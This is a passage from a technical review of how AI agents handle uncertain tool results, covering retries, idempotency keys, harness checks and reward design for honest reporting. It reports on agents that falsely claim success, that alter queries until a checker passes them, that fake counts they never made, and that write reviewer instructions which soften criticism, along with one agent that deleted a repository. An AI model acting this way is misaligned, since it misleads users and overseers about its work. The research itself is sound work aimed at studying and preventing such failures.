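| **Repeat with a different key or none** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Don't repeat** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. Without one, neither repeating the request nor not repeating it is right in all three situations. This is the ambiguity problem described in the section on silent failures.

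An agent can treat an empty result as proof of absence only after enough time has passed. Let t₀ be the time it sent the request, Δ the longest the request can take to have its effect, and λ the longest the effect can take to become visible. The read must then happen at a time t with

t > t₀ + Δ + λ

Until Δ has passed, an empty result means "unknown". Li notes that few services publish a value for Δ, and without one the agent can never treat an empty result as conclusive.

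Li tested software that made an agent wait before repeating a request, until an assumed maximum delay (Δ) and the documented visibility lag had passed, and then checked. When delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, agents finished correctly without duplicates in 43% of runs if Δ was assumed to be 60 seconds, and in 99% if it was assumed to be 120 seconds. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. With idempotency keys available for every write, agents reached 92% in about one minute.

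The agent also needs to know λ. When Li removed the statements about visibility lag and consistency from the tools' documentation, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%.

Forcing every result into pass or fail loses information. In *AgentEval* (2026), checks that could return pass, fail or unknown were run on 30 completed agent runs and gave 23 passes, two failures and five unknowns. A simpler check of whether the agent had reached its goal counted the five unknowns as failures along with the two actual failures.

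### Verify before retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose a procedure called verify-before-retry. For the $480 payment, it works like this:

1. The agent creates a key for the payment and sends it with the request. The request times out.
2. The agent waits.
3. It looks for the payment with a read-only query, comparing the recipient, amount and invoice number.
4. If the payment is there, it stops.
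5. If the answer is unknown, it waits and looks again.
6. If the payment is absent, it sends the request again with the same key.

A clear refusal, such as a declined card, isn't ambiguous, so the procedure ends there without a repeat.

In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Leach recommends roughly doubling the wait after each failed attempt and adding a random amount. The longer waits give an overloaded server time to recover, and the random amount keeps clients that failed together from retrying at the same moment.

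The published procedure returns "failure" when the agent runs out of attempts, even if the last answer was "unknown". As printed, and with the study's limit of one retry, it returns "failure" straight after the retry, without reading the response. The researchers' program may differ from the printed version, but anyone who copies the procedure should add a final check and an "unresolved" result.

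### How an idempotency key works

The agent generates a unique key for one intended action and sends it with the request. The server stores the key with the state of the request. Leach describes three cases in which a client repeats a request with the same key. If the first request never arrived, the server has no record of the key and processes the payment normally. If the first request stopped halfway, the server resumes the work, or starts again if it had undone the first attempt. If the payment succeeded and only the reply was lost, the server returns the stored result without charging again.

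The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has been working on a common format for idempotency keys. In the October 2026 draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) recommend a long random value as the key. The server can store a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum of its contents, to detect a key reused for a different request. They warn that a client can't assume a server will honour a key unless that behaviour is documented for that server.

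According to *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe stores the first result for each idempotency key and returns it for every repeat, even if that result was a server error. An agent that keeps using the same key may therefore keep getting the same error, and it would have to establish that the payment doesn't exist before starting a new request with a new key. Stripe may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a repeat with a deleted key as a new payment.

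Error codes for keys also differ between services. In the draft by Jena and colleagues, 409 means the first request is still running, so the agent should wait, and 422 means the key belongs to a different request. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, a guide for merchants who sell through ChatGPT, uses 409 when the key belongs to a different request. An agent that relies on the code alone could wait for a payment that isn't being processed.

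The key must stay the same between attempts. In Li's experiments with delayed requests, agents repeated a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 other repeats, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these repeats caused duplicates. Twice an agent made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times this caused a duplicate. Agents usually use keys when they can. When Li made keys available for every write, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

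Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time period. The procedure passes the same key to each of its own attempts. But if the model makes a new call later, or slightly rewords a message before resending it, the formula can produce a different key, which removes the protection.

A model can also pick the wrong key when it repeats a request. *RetryBench* showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for repeating a request, and in some versions a second, invalid key. Without the second key, Luna repeated the request safely in 40 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10 of 40. The larger models Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

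Many services don't support keys. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from lost replies on twelve workflows, only three of which had servers that recognised keys. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, attaching keys raised the recovery rate from 21% to 33%, counting only runs in which the agent could do the task without a fault. When the researchers made all twelve servers recognise keys, the rate was 97%.

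### Evidence for checking before retrying

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested their procedure in August 2026, in 300 simulated runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. They used the customer and invoice tasks from the first section and ran each method 25 times per task at each of three fault levels. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out, and the simulator also injected delayed visibility, partial success and conflicting writes.

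The table gives the share of runs in which the agent repeated an effect that should have happened once.

| Task | Fault level | Retry without checking | Verify before retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | Low | 20% | 0% |
| **Customer** | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| **Customer** | High | 72% | 20% |
| **Invoice** | Low | 32% | 0% |
| **Invoice** | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| **Invoice** | High | 76% | 20% |

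At the high fault level, success rose from 64% to 100% on the customer task and from 96% to 100% on the invoice task.

The reductions are large, but the comparison favours the new procedure because the researchers prompted the baseline agent to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. Many current models check without such software, as Li's results for lost replies showed. The procedure added checks and keys together, so these runs can't separate their effects. The researchers also wrote the checks by hand for the two tasks, and an agent facing an unfamiliar service wouldn't have them.

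The samples are also small, so a rate of 20% means five runs out of 25. The paper's summary calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but its results for the low and medium fault levels of the customer task narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The customer task requires exactly one welcome message, yet at the high fault level every run with the new procedure counted as a success, even though a fifth of them contained duplicates. Either the duplicates were of something other than the welcome message, or the success test missed them.

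A separate experiment on the customer task, at the medium fault level, compared three versions of the agent. The version that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and created duplicates in 42%. The version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and created duplicates in 20%, while the version that checked and then retried succeeded in 72% and created duplicates in 28%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so the experiment supports checking but doesn't show that retrying after a check does harm.

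Retrying may have added little here because the simulator's timeouts come only after the server has started or finished the action, so a repeat is probably rarely needed. Sah and colleagues also tested requests that failed before they had any effect. Simply repeating the request recovered 78% of these runs without duplicates, and checking first did about as well (77%). Checking is most useful when the action may already have happened.

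Oddly, an agent that never retried still caused duplicates in a fifth of runs, and the paper doesn't explain why. The software may have reported "failure" after an unclear check, and the model may then have called the tool again on its own. The software didn't pass unclear results to the model, so the model had no sign that the action might have worked.

### Repair, undo or ask

A check may also find that only part of the action succeeded. Repeating the whole action could duplicate that part, so the agent should complete only what is missing. For example, if 250 of 500 rows were inserted, it should insert only the other 250.

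When a check finds a problem, the agent needs a tool that can repair it. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows halfway through a change. Retrying without a check never led to recovery, and checking first raised the recovery rate only to 26%. All of those recoveries came from one workflow, where the check found that a new cloud service was already running, so the agent could direct traffic to it. In another workflow, the interruption left behind a lock file that blocked further commands, and the procedure had no step for removing it. When replies were lost in the same four workflows, checking raised the recovery rate from 43% to 75%.

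Undoing an action is a separate operation that can also fail or time out. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that undoing an action doesn't erase everything it caused. Deleting the record of a message doesn't recall the message from someone who has received it. Undoing is also risky while the outcome is unknown, because an agent trying to cancel a payment may find nothing to cancel, and the payment may arrive afterwards.

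If the agent can't find evidence of the outcome or safely repeat the action, it can ask someone with better access. Li's sandbox included a simulated operator who could see what had happened. On one social media platform, agents couldn't look up their posts, and the stronger models asked the operator in 87% of runs where the post might already have gone up. They caused duplicates in 13% of those runs, compared with about 30% for similar writes that they could look up. Li's explanation is that agents didn't ask when they had a lookup because they trusted it, even though it couldn't yet show the effect. This is plausible, though the services also differed in other ways.

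Time spent on one of these choices leaves less for the others. A key may expire while the agent waits, and an operator may not answer before the deadline. Zhu and colleagues tested two small-scale setups with locally run models in 58 simulated cases, with software that blocked unsafe actions. The models reached a confirmed safe completion in 9 cases when given only the evidence, and in 30 cases when also given a planning program's recommendation for the next step. Elaborate planning may not be necessary, since in a separate test three simpler programs completed as many cases as the planner did (28 of 37).

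### Reporting an unconfirmed outcome

Suppose the agent has run out of time and still doesn't know whether the supplier got the $480. An honest report would be:

"I sent the $480 payment at 2:02, but I could not confirm that it arrived. It wasn't in the payment list at 2:20 and may still go through. I recommend checking with the bank before paying again."

With this wording, the agent separates what it did from what it doesn't know and warns the user about the one step that could do harm. "The invoice is paid" would be false if the money never arrived, and the agent would lack good evidence for it even if the money did arrive. "The payment failed" sounds more careful but is equally unsupported, and it could lead the user to pay twice. "There has been a serious error and your money may be missing" would alarm the user needlessly, because a timeout and an empty list don't suggest that any money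 is lost.

Agents rarely report that an operation's outcome is uncertain. Li gave them a closing form with a field for such operations. In 80% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent marked the task as completed and left that field empty.

An agent can also report too much doubt. If it adds "I could not confirm this" to every action, the user can't tell which one needs attention. Reporting an action as unresolved is also a poor result when the agent could have finished it safely. In another version of the *RetryBench* test, the prompt described the invalid key as unrelated and not a recommendation. Luna caused no duplicates, but in 18 of 40 decisions it left the request unresolved, although repeating the request with the original key would have completed the task without risk.

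## A habit of the agent or a rule of the surrounding software

An agent can report honestly on an unconfirmed payment only if something has checked the payment list. The agent may have checked it out of habit before reporting the payment. Or the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools, may query the list after every payment and not let the agent finish until the right entry is there. The harness runs this check regardless of what the model tends to do.

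Many systems fall between the two. The software may just remind the agent to check, or it may run the check itself and pass on a warning that the agent can ignore.

### The case for a rule

A rule in the surrounding software applies to every run and every model, while agents check unevenly on their own. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven coding models ran a recognisable check after only 6.2 to 13.6% of their editing turns, before the next edit or the end of the run.

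A rule can also make the check independent of the agent's account of its work. *StateAct* (2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a computer. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker starts with only the user's instruction and access to the machine, without editing tools. It never sees the agent's messages or plan, so a confident summary can't influence it. It has to find the file or database named in the task, and evidence in a side file the agent created doesn't count. If something is missing, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix it.

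*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that agents must produce evidence of their work and that the harness, not the user or the model's own reasoning, should verify it. The paper concedes that an unreliable test will still produce wrong verdicts. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore distinguishes faulty work from a broken checker, using a declaration of what the agent may not tamper with.

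Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, tested SpecHarness, a system that turns a task's written instructions into requirements and lets the agent finish only when there is evidence that the mandatory ones are met. Across seven models and 87 tasks, the share of runs that ended in an accepted but false claim of completion fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. Of that 20-point drop, 12 points came from a rise in the share of tasks completed, from 61.1% to 73.1%, and 8 came from failed runs that the software no longer accepted. The system also gave agents feedback and a chance to repair their work, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of refusing to let them finish without evidence.

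Written instructions can achieve some of this without a rule. In *VeriHarness* (2026), existing coding agents given a checking procedure as text achieved most of the gain that a program produced by carrying out the same procedure. But results with Anthropic's Opus were weaker on two benchmarks, possibly because the host software affected how well the model followed the procedure.

### The case for a habit

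Somebody has to write each rule, as Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues did for their two tasks. An agent that encounters a new tool has no such rule, but it can often find a read-only command to check whether its action succeeded.

Some requirements are also hard to turn into rules. SpecHarness treats ambiguous or subjective requirements as advice, because no program can reliably test them. Software can confirm that an agent sent a reply to a customer, but judging whether the reply answers the complaint is much harder.

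To some extent, agents already check their work by habit. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They found the first moment when each run contained a complete solution, recreated that state, and ran the official test on it. After first reaching a complete solution, the agents checked it in 99.5% of runs. This is consistent with the 6.2 to 13.6% above, which is the rate of checks after each round of edits. An agent can make many edits without checking them and still test the finished work.

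The agents' accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between their first complete solution and their final one, although nobody had written checks for them to use. But they detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions and repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected. When the agents checked a solution and found no error, it was right 51.5% of the time.

The earlier section on independent checks used the ratio of how often a check passes failed work to how often it passes successful work. That ratio is about 0.43 for these agents' checks and 0.11 for the database query in the refund example, so the agents' checks provide evidence, but much weaker evidence than a good query. Improving the checks would help more than running them more often.

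### A model that gained nothing from verification

Wang built AFT-Bench to measure what a tool feature adds. It compares matched pairs of runs that have the same task, starting state, injected fault and model, and differ only in what the tools offer. In the verification test, a tool wrongly reports success or failure, and only one run in each pair lets the agent get authoritative evidence of whether the postcondition holds.

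Verification reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 pairs (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). In a separate test where the tool completed only part of an action and overstated the result, the reduction was 51.9 points, but the interval was wider (25.9 to 77.8) because there were only 27 pairs.

The reduction averaged 27.8 points but varied widely between the three models. It was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol could use the evidence it received, but it already reported cautiously enough to avoid these false claims without it. Wang concludes that a model's own behaviour can partly substitute for verification. The comparison between models is exploratory because it rests on only eight groups of tasks.

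In this case, cautious reporting replaced a check. An agent that reports "I couldn't confirm the refund" makes no false claim, but the customer still doesn't know whether the money is coming. The score counts only wrong claims, so it wouldn't show whether the evidence made Sol's reports more useful.

### Warnings that agents notice and ignore

Dip and colleagues studied failures that give the agent less reason to be cautious. Ten of the 15 public research services mentioned earlier ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code.

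To see how agents handle such failures, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many met two or three conditions. The service returned only a count. The injected faults repeated on every call, so asking again didn't help. Their system, SilentGuard, sends extra queries and tests whether the counts are consistent:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A working service returns 90 for the samples that passed and 30 for those that failed, which add up to 120. A service that ignores the quality filter returns 120 both times. Neither response looks wrong by itself, but together they add up to 240 instead of 120.

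The table shows how often seven open models gave a wrong count when there was a fault.

| What the software does | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warns the agent that the check failed | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warns the agent and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withholds the count and accepts only checked ones | 1.7% | 0–4% |

The agents noticed the warnings. In tests, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 with the warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. They apparently treated a number as required. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers, but only when combined with the warning. Without the warning, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. Even with both, one model was wrong 59% of the time. Withholding the count was the only measure that worked on every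 model.

Enforcement also depends on good evidence. The researchers had a language-model judge assess the counts, with and without the results of the extra queries. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| | Judge only advises | Software withholds what the judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the extra queries** | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| **With the extra queries** | 71.2% | 6.1% |

A rule that blocked results on the judge's impression alone was nearly useless.

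SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by not answering. When a fault was present, it reduced the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. Without a fault, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of runs had a fault, guarded agents would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

The check also misses faults that keep the counts consistent. After the researchers finalized the design, they wrote six fault types and tested the software on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A version that tried to calculate the right count itself did worse, returning 49 wrong repairs marked as verified across 216 tasks.

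On nine real services, with one filter name wrong in the documentation, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. A much simpler rule, which rejects any parameter missing from the service's published list, did just as well, with 21.0% wrong. All these experiments concern information that agents read. The researchers suggest confirming a write by reading it back, but they didn't test this.

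### Warnings that offer another way forward

Outcome Monitors, a system by Panthi and Abdelfattah, learns from fault-free runs what normal responses look like, for example that a price is always positive, that an order's status is one of a few words, or that a total equals the sum of its items. When a response breaks such a pattern, the system adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. It never withholds the response, and the agent can ignore the note.

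On difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool use with injected faults, four models completed 10.9% of tasks without the notes and 28.1% with them. A fifth model, tested separately, completed 5 of 80 without the notes and 20 of 80 with them.

The results were mixed elsewhere. In τ-bench's retail tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 100 runs without the notes and 55 with them. The whole gain came from runs with an invalid order status, where completions rose from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the fault was a payment total that didn't add up, the model completed 35 of 50 either way. On AppWorld, it completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without the notes. Most of the AppWorld faults didn't stop the agent from finishing, so the notes had little room to improve the result.

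The list of other tools seems to be the useful part of the notes. Notes without it did no better than no notes, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. Describing the problem in more detail made no measurable difference.

This helps explain why warnings worked here and hardly at all in the catalogue experiment. The ToolMaze notes gave the agent another way to do the task, while a plain warning about a count only flagged the number as bad. When Dip and colleagues added the names of recovery tools to their warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%. Most of that drop came from agents admitting that they couldn't determine the count, and they didn't find the correct count more often.

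Outcome Monitors can detect only the kinds of problem it has learned to recognize. Panthi and Abdelfattah also injected faults that were based on published incidents and written by someone who had not seen the system's rules. With one model, it detected about 46% of them. It caught 83% of errors that showed up in structured values, such as numbers, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, five tasks succeeded only with the system's notes and five succeeded only without them.

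### When the software should step in

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 ways for software to prompt or perform checks, using selected tasks from Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, averaged across seven models.

| Form of intervention | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
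|---|---|---|
| Instruction to check, given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Demand to recheck before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The first three forms rely on the agent's own checks. Gates that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised costs by 48 to 76%, while a cheap separate reviewer added at most 25%. In one task, an agent tested its search pattern and declared success. The reviewer then tried a log line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the pattern.

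Prompting an agent to check its work can also do damage if the checks aren't read-only. Qwen3.7-Max, instructed to verify its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed a script that the task required, and the run failed. The same model had passed the task without the instruction.

A gate at the end has a different weakness, because it runs after the agent has already acted. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested one on retail customer-service tasks. It stopped 83 of 137 failed runs and wrongly held back 16 of 92 correct ones. Rejecting a run only prevents the system from treating the task as finished, and doesn't reverse a refund to the wrong card.

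The check used the agent's own model, which read at most the last eight messages and couldn't see the database. It was still useful because 60% of the runs it judged had failed. If only 5% had failed, then at the same error rates it would have held back more than five correct runs for every failed one. The researchers' formula for the gate's value doesn't account for this, because it counts a correct run as a success even when the gate rejects it.

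### Whether one can replace the other

GPT-5.6 Sol's caution in AFT-Bench, the best evidence that a good habit makes software checks unnecessary, did not carry over to the catalogue experiment. There, Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of unguarded runs with a fault, more than any of the other nine models. A plausible explanation is that Sol becomes cautious when the outcome of an action is in doubt, and an ordinary-looking count raises no doubt.

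Dip and colleagues also told Sol and two related models to run the consistency check themselves. Wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer. When the software ran the check, accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%. The models were following an instruction rather than a trained habit, but software was clearly better for a mechanical check like this one.

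Some failures also can't be fixed by any habit of the agent, such as when the record it needs to continue from no longer exists. In AFT-Bench's matched runs, tools that could resume an interrupted operation, or that kept its record after a crash, raised the recovery rate from 0 to 100 percent for all three models.

Software checks don't make the habit unnecessary either. They miss faults that nobody anticipated, and the agent still has to respond well to the faults they catch. With Outcome Monitors, 230 of the 320 ToolMaze runs still failed. In one version of the catalogue experiment, the software accepted only checked counts but left the rejected count visible. Some agents kept changing the query until its count passed, then reported that count, although the changed query answered a different question. This accounted for 130 of that version's 266 wrong answers.

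How much to rely on each depends largely on how often a check raises false alarms. SilentGuard withholds a result only if it estimates the check's false-alarm rate at 1% or less, and otherwise just warns the agent. Li and colleagues tested SpecHarness without such a restriction, letting it block runs based on checks that hadn't proved reliable enough. With GPT-5.6 Sol, false completions fell from 6.9% to 5.7% of runs, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 85.1% to 79.3%. An exact lookup of a payment by its unique identifier is a good candidate for a rule. A less certain sign, such as an unusually low total, is better passed to an agent that can investigate it.

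## Training an agent to check and to report what it found

In the catalogue experiment, agents noticed SilentGuard's warnings but usually reported the suspect count anyway. Training that rewards agents for looking for evidence and acting on it could make them do both with any tool.

### What a reward on the final state teaches

In the simplest kind of training, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the postcondition holds at the end of the run and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an action has worked with probability 0.7, and a perfect check reduces the reward by 0.05. If the agent can repair any failure it finds, checking raises its average reward from 0.70 to 0.95.

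If the agent can't repair the failure, the final state is the same whether or not it checks, so checking just lowers the reward to 0.65. Rewarding the final state therefore encourages checks that lead to a repair and discourages all others. Because an honestly reported failure and a false claim of success both get a reward of 0, as they do in benchmarks, an agent that finds a refund can't go through has no reason to tell the customer.

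The reward for useful checks is also weak when silent failures are rare. With the first refund tool from the earlier sections, 2.1% of success messages are false and the database query catches 90% of those failures, so a check can change the outcome of about one run in 53. Many training methods compare a small group of attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If all 16 attempts in a group include the check, it adds a step to each of them but has about a 74% chance of changing none of their outcomes.

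The agent must also make some checks before training can reinforce them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a behaviour can't become more common if none of the model's attempts show it. An agent that never queries the database would first need examples of other agents doing so.

### A training environment with unreliable tools

A better training environment would contain tools that sometimes return "success" without doing anything. Most calls should still work, and some error messages should be false, such as a timeout error after a refund has gone through. Otherwise the agent could do well by believing every message or by believing none.

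The agent also needs ways to inspect the state, with a small penalty for each check. Some checks should be useless, such as reading a cache that the faulty tool also reads, so that the agent can learn which checks are independent of the tool. Some failures should be impossible to repair, because in those cases a reward based on the final state gives the agent no reason to report honestly.

At the end of a task, the agent reports what happened, and a program compares the report with the database. This comparison is easier in training than in real use because the designers injected the faults and know the true state. They still have to write a postcondition for every task, and an incomplete postcondition would reward false reports.

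### A reward for accurate reports

Suppose the agent's report includes a probability q that the postcondition holds. Let y be 1 if it does hold and 0 if it doesn't, and let the agent lose (q − y)². If the agent's true credence, its own probability that the action worked, is b, its average loss is

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The term (q − b)² is zero only if the agent's stated credence q equals its true credence b, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by being honest. The term b(1 − b) is the penalty that remains because the agent doesn't know the outcome. An agent with a credence of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.

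A perfect check removes the entire loss of 0.21, so it is worthwhile if running it adds a loss of less than 0.21. The database query, with the error rates given earlier, reduces the loss from 0.21 to about 0.06, so it is worthwhile if running it adds less than 0.15. Reading the shared cache doesn't reduce the loss at all, so running that check would only add to it.

This loss also discourages needless checks. After a success message from the first refund tool, the agent's credence should be 0.979, which leaves an average loss of only 0.021. A check that carries a penalty of 0.05 is then worthwhile only if the agent can also repair the failure and the repair is valuable enough.

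Adding the loss to the reward on the final state gives

R = y − (q − y)² − c·n

where n is the number of checks and c the cost of each. The table shows the average reward in the example with a credence of 0.7 and a perfect check that costs 0.05.

| Reward | No check | Check, but no repair possible | Check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final state only** | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| **Final state and report** | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

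When the reward includes the report, checking is worthwhile even if the agent can't repair anything, because checking lets it report the outcome correctly. If the action failed, an agent that says so scores 0 before any deduction for checks, and one that claims to be certain of success scores −1.

An agent could also become certain of the outcome by failing on purpose. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that the same reward gives an agent no incentive to do this. They used the reward, without the penalty for checks, to train models to answer questions. An agent that states its true credence b receives b − b(1 − b) = b² on average, so making success more likely always increases its average reward.

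That result depends on the size of the penalty. If a developer tripled the penalty for inaccurate reports to encourage honesty, failing on purpose would earn more than any attempt with less than a two-thirds chance of success. Damani and colleagues also warn against the logarithmic score, another common way to score probabilities, because its penalty has no upper limit. With that score, an attempt with a 50% chance of success would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than failing on purpose and reporting the failure.

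The reward also treats a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund alike. A developer could multiply y and the report penalty by the amount at stake and leave the deduction for each check unchanged. This would make checking large refunds worthwhile without giving the agent a reason to fail deliberately.

Another gap is that a customer may see only the closing message, not q. An agent could enter 0.7 for q in a form and still write "Your refund has been processed". Training would also have to score the message, which would probably require a language model to judge how certain the wording sounds.

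### Training agents to recover from errors

Existing methods train parts of this behaviour. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to recover from tool errors. They injected errors into recorded tasks and had GPT-5 write what the agent should do next, such as correcting its request, switching to another tool, or stopping with an explanation. They trained four open models on more than 50,000 examples, about 80% of which contained failures. When an error occurs in use, the system also looks up the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and follows the recovery recorded for it.

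Gemma-3 12B recovered from 23.75% of failures before training, and from 89.68% after training and with stored examples to look up (89.86% in the paper's summary). With training alone, it recovered from 61.4%. Training accounts for about 38 points of the gain, and looking up examples adds another 28.

The agent's reports improved too. Before training, Gemma falsely claimed success after 71.0% of failures, compared with 17.5% for the full system. The examples probably helped because some ended with an honest explanation of why the task had failed.

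PALADIN trains recovery much more than checking. The researchers mention silent failures as one kind of fault they could inject, but nearly all the errors they list are visible, such as a denied permission or malformed data. They also teach agents to retry after a timeout, which could issue a refund twice if the first request succeeded.

The size of the gains is uncertain because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results. It may have given higher scores to recoveries like those it wrote to train the agents. The paper also gives two task success rates for the same Gemma system, 78.38% and 87.4%.

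### Training agents to report honestly

OpenAI's confessions method, mentioned earlier, trains only reporting. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, a second report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

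OpenAI found that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases where the model followed its instructions. If it broke instructions in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool. The model's answers seemed to improve but got worse, while its confessions became more accurate. Apparently, the model could earn the confession reward more easily by admitting the trick than by inventing a convincing lie. This is a good reason to reward reports separately from the task, since a developer may be unable to make the task grader reliable.

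Confessions are much less useful against silent failures. OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from real confusion, often because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. An agent that trusts a false success message also doesn't know it has failed, so it could honestly report that it has nothing to confess. The method can train on cases where nobody knows whether the model complied, but a grader with access only to the agent's record can't detect that a refund is missing from the database.

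Damani and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to report how confident it was. They used 20,000 questions that came with several paragraphs of text. For some questions, they removed one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to recognise when its evidence was incomplete. They compared their reward with the ordinary one, which is given only for correct answers.

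| | Ordinary training | With squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on the trained type of question** | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| **Calibration error on the same questions** | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| **Calibration error on six other sets of questions** | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the other sets of questions, the untrained model's error was 0.40, so ordinary training made its confidence less accurate. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts the same kind of squared-error loss and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

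A model can have a low calibration error without assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. If the trained model had assigned every answer a confidence of 62.1%, which was its overall accuracy, its calibration error would have been zero and its average squared error 0.235. Its actual average squared error was 0.21, only slightly better.

An agent can know that a tool's success messages are true 97.9% of the time without knowing whether a particular refund arrived. Training on reports can teach it the general rate. To find out about the particular refund, it usually has to check the state, and none of these three methods rewards doing that.

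### Checks that are only for show

An agent rewarded for every check could learn to run useless ones, such as listing the same directory ten times. Penalizing each check avoids that problem, but useless checks can become more common even without a reward for checking.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to predict how common a model's traits become during training. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Another trait still spread when the researchers made it more common among good actions, and it declined when they made it more common among bad ones.

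Rereading a summary could spread in the same way. If an agent that plans carefully succeeds more often and also tends to reread its summary before finishing, training would reinforce the rereading along with the planning. A penalty for each check discourages this only if it outweighs the benefit of the planning, and a high penalty would also discourage useful checks. It would be better to train on many tasks in which a careful agent fails unless it looks at the actual state.

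An agent can also delegate its checking to a reviewer and still get only a superficial check. In the post for Redwood Research discussed earlier, Greenblatt observes that when AIs set up reviewers for their own work, their instructions sometimes lead to much less critical reviews. He tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to downplay problems. He also describes write-ups that convinced reviewers the agent had done work it hadn't. Training that rewards a reviewer's approval could reinforce both behaviours.

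An agent may report checks it never made. OpenAI gives a mild example in which a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model reasoned that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it said the counts were wrong.

A grader that sees only the closing message will reward the claim "I checked the database" even if the agent never checked. Training should therefore count checks from the log of tool calls. Inventing a check does not increase the squared-error reward, which depends only on the stated probability and the true outcome. But developers often combine several rewards, and a grader that gives higher scores to thorough-sounding answers could still reward an invented check.

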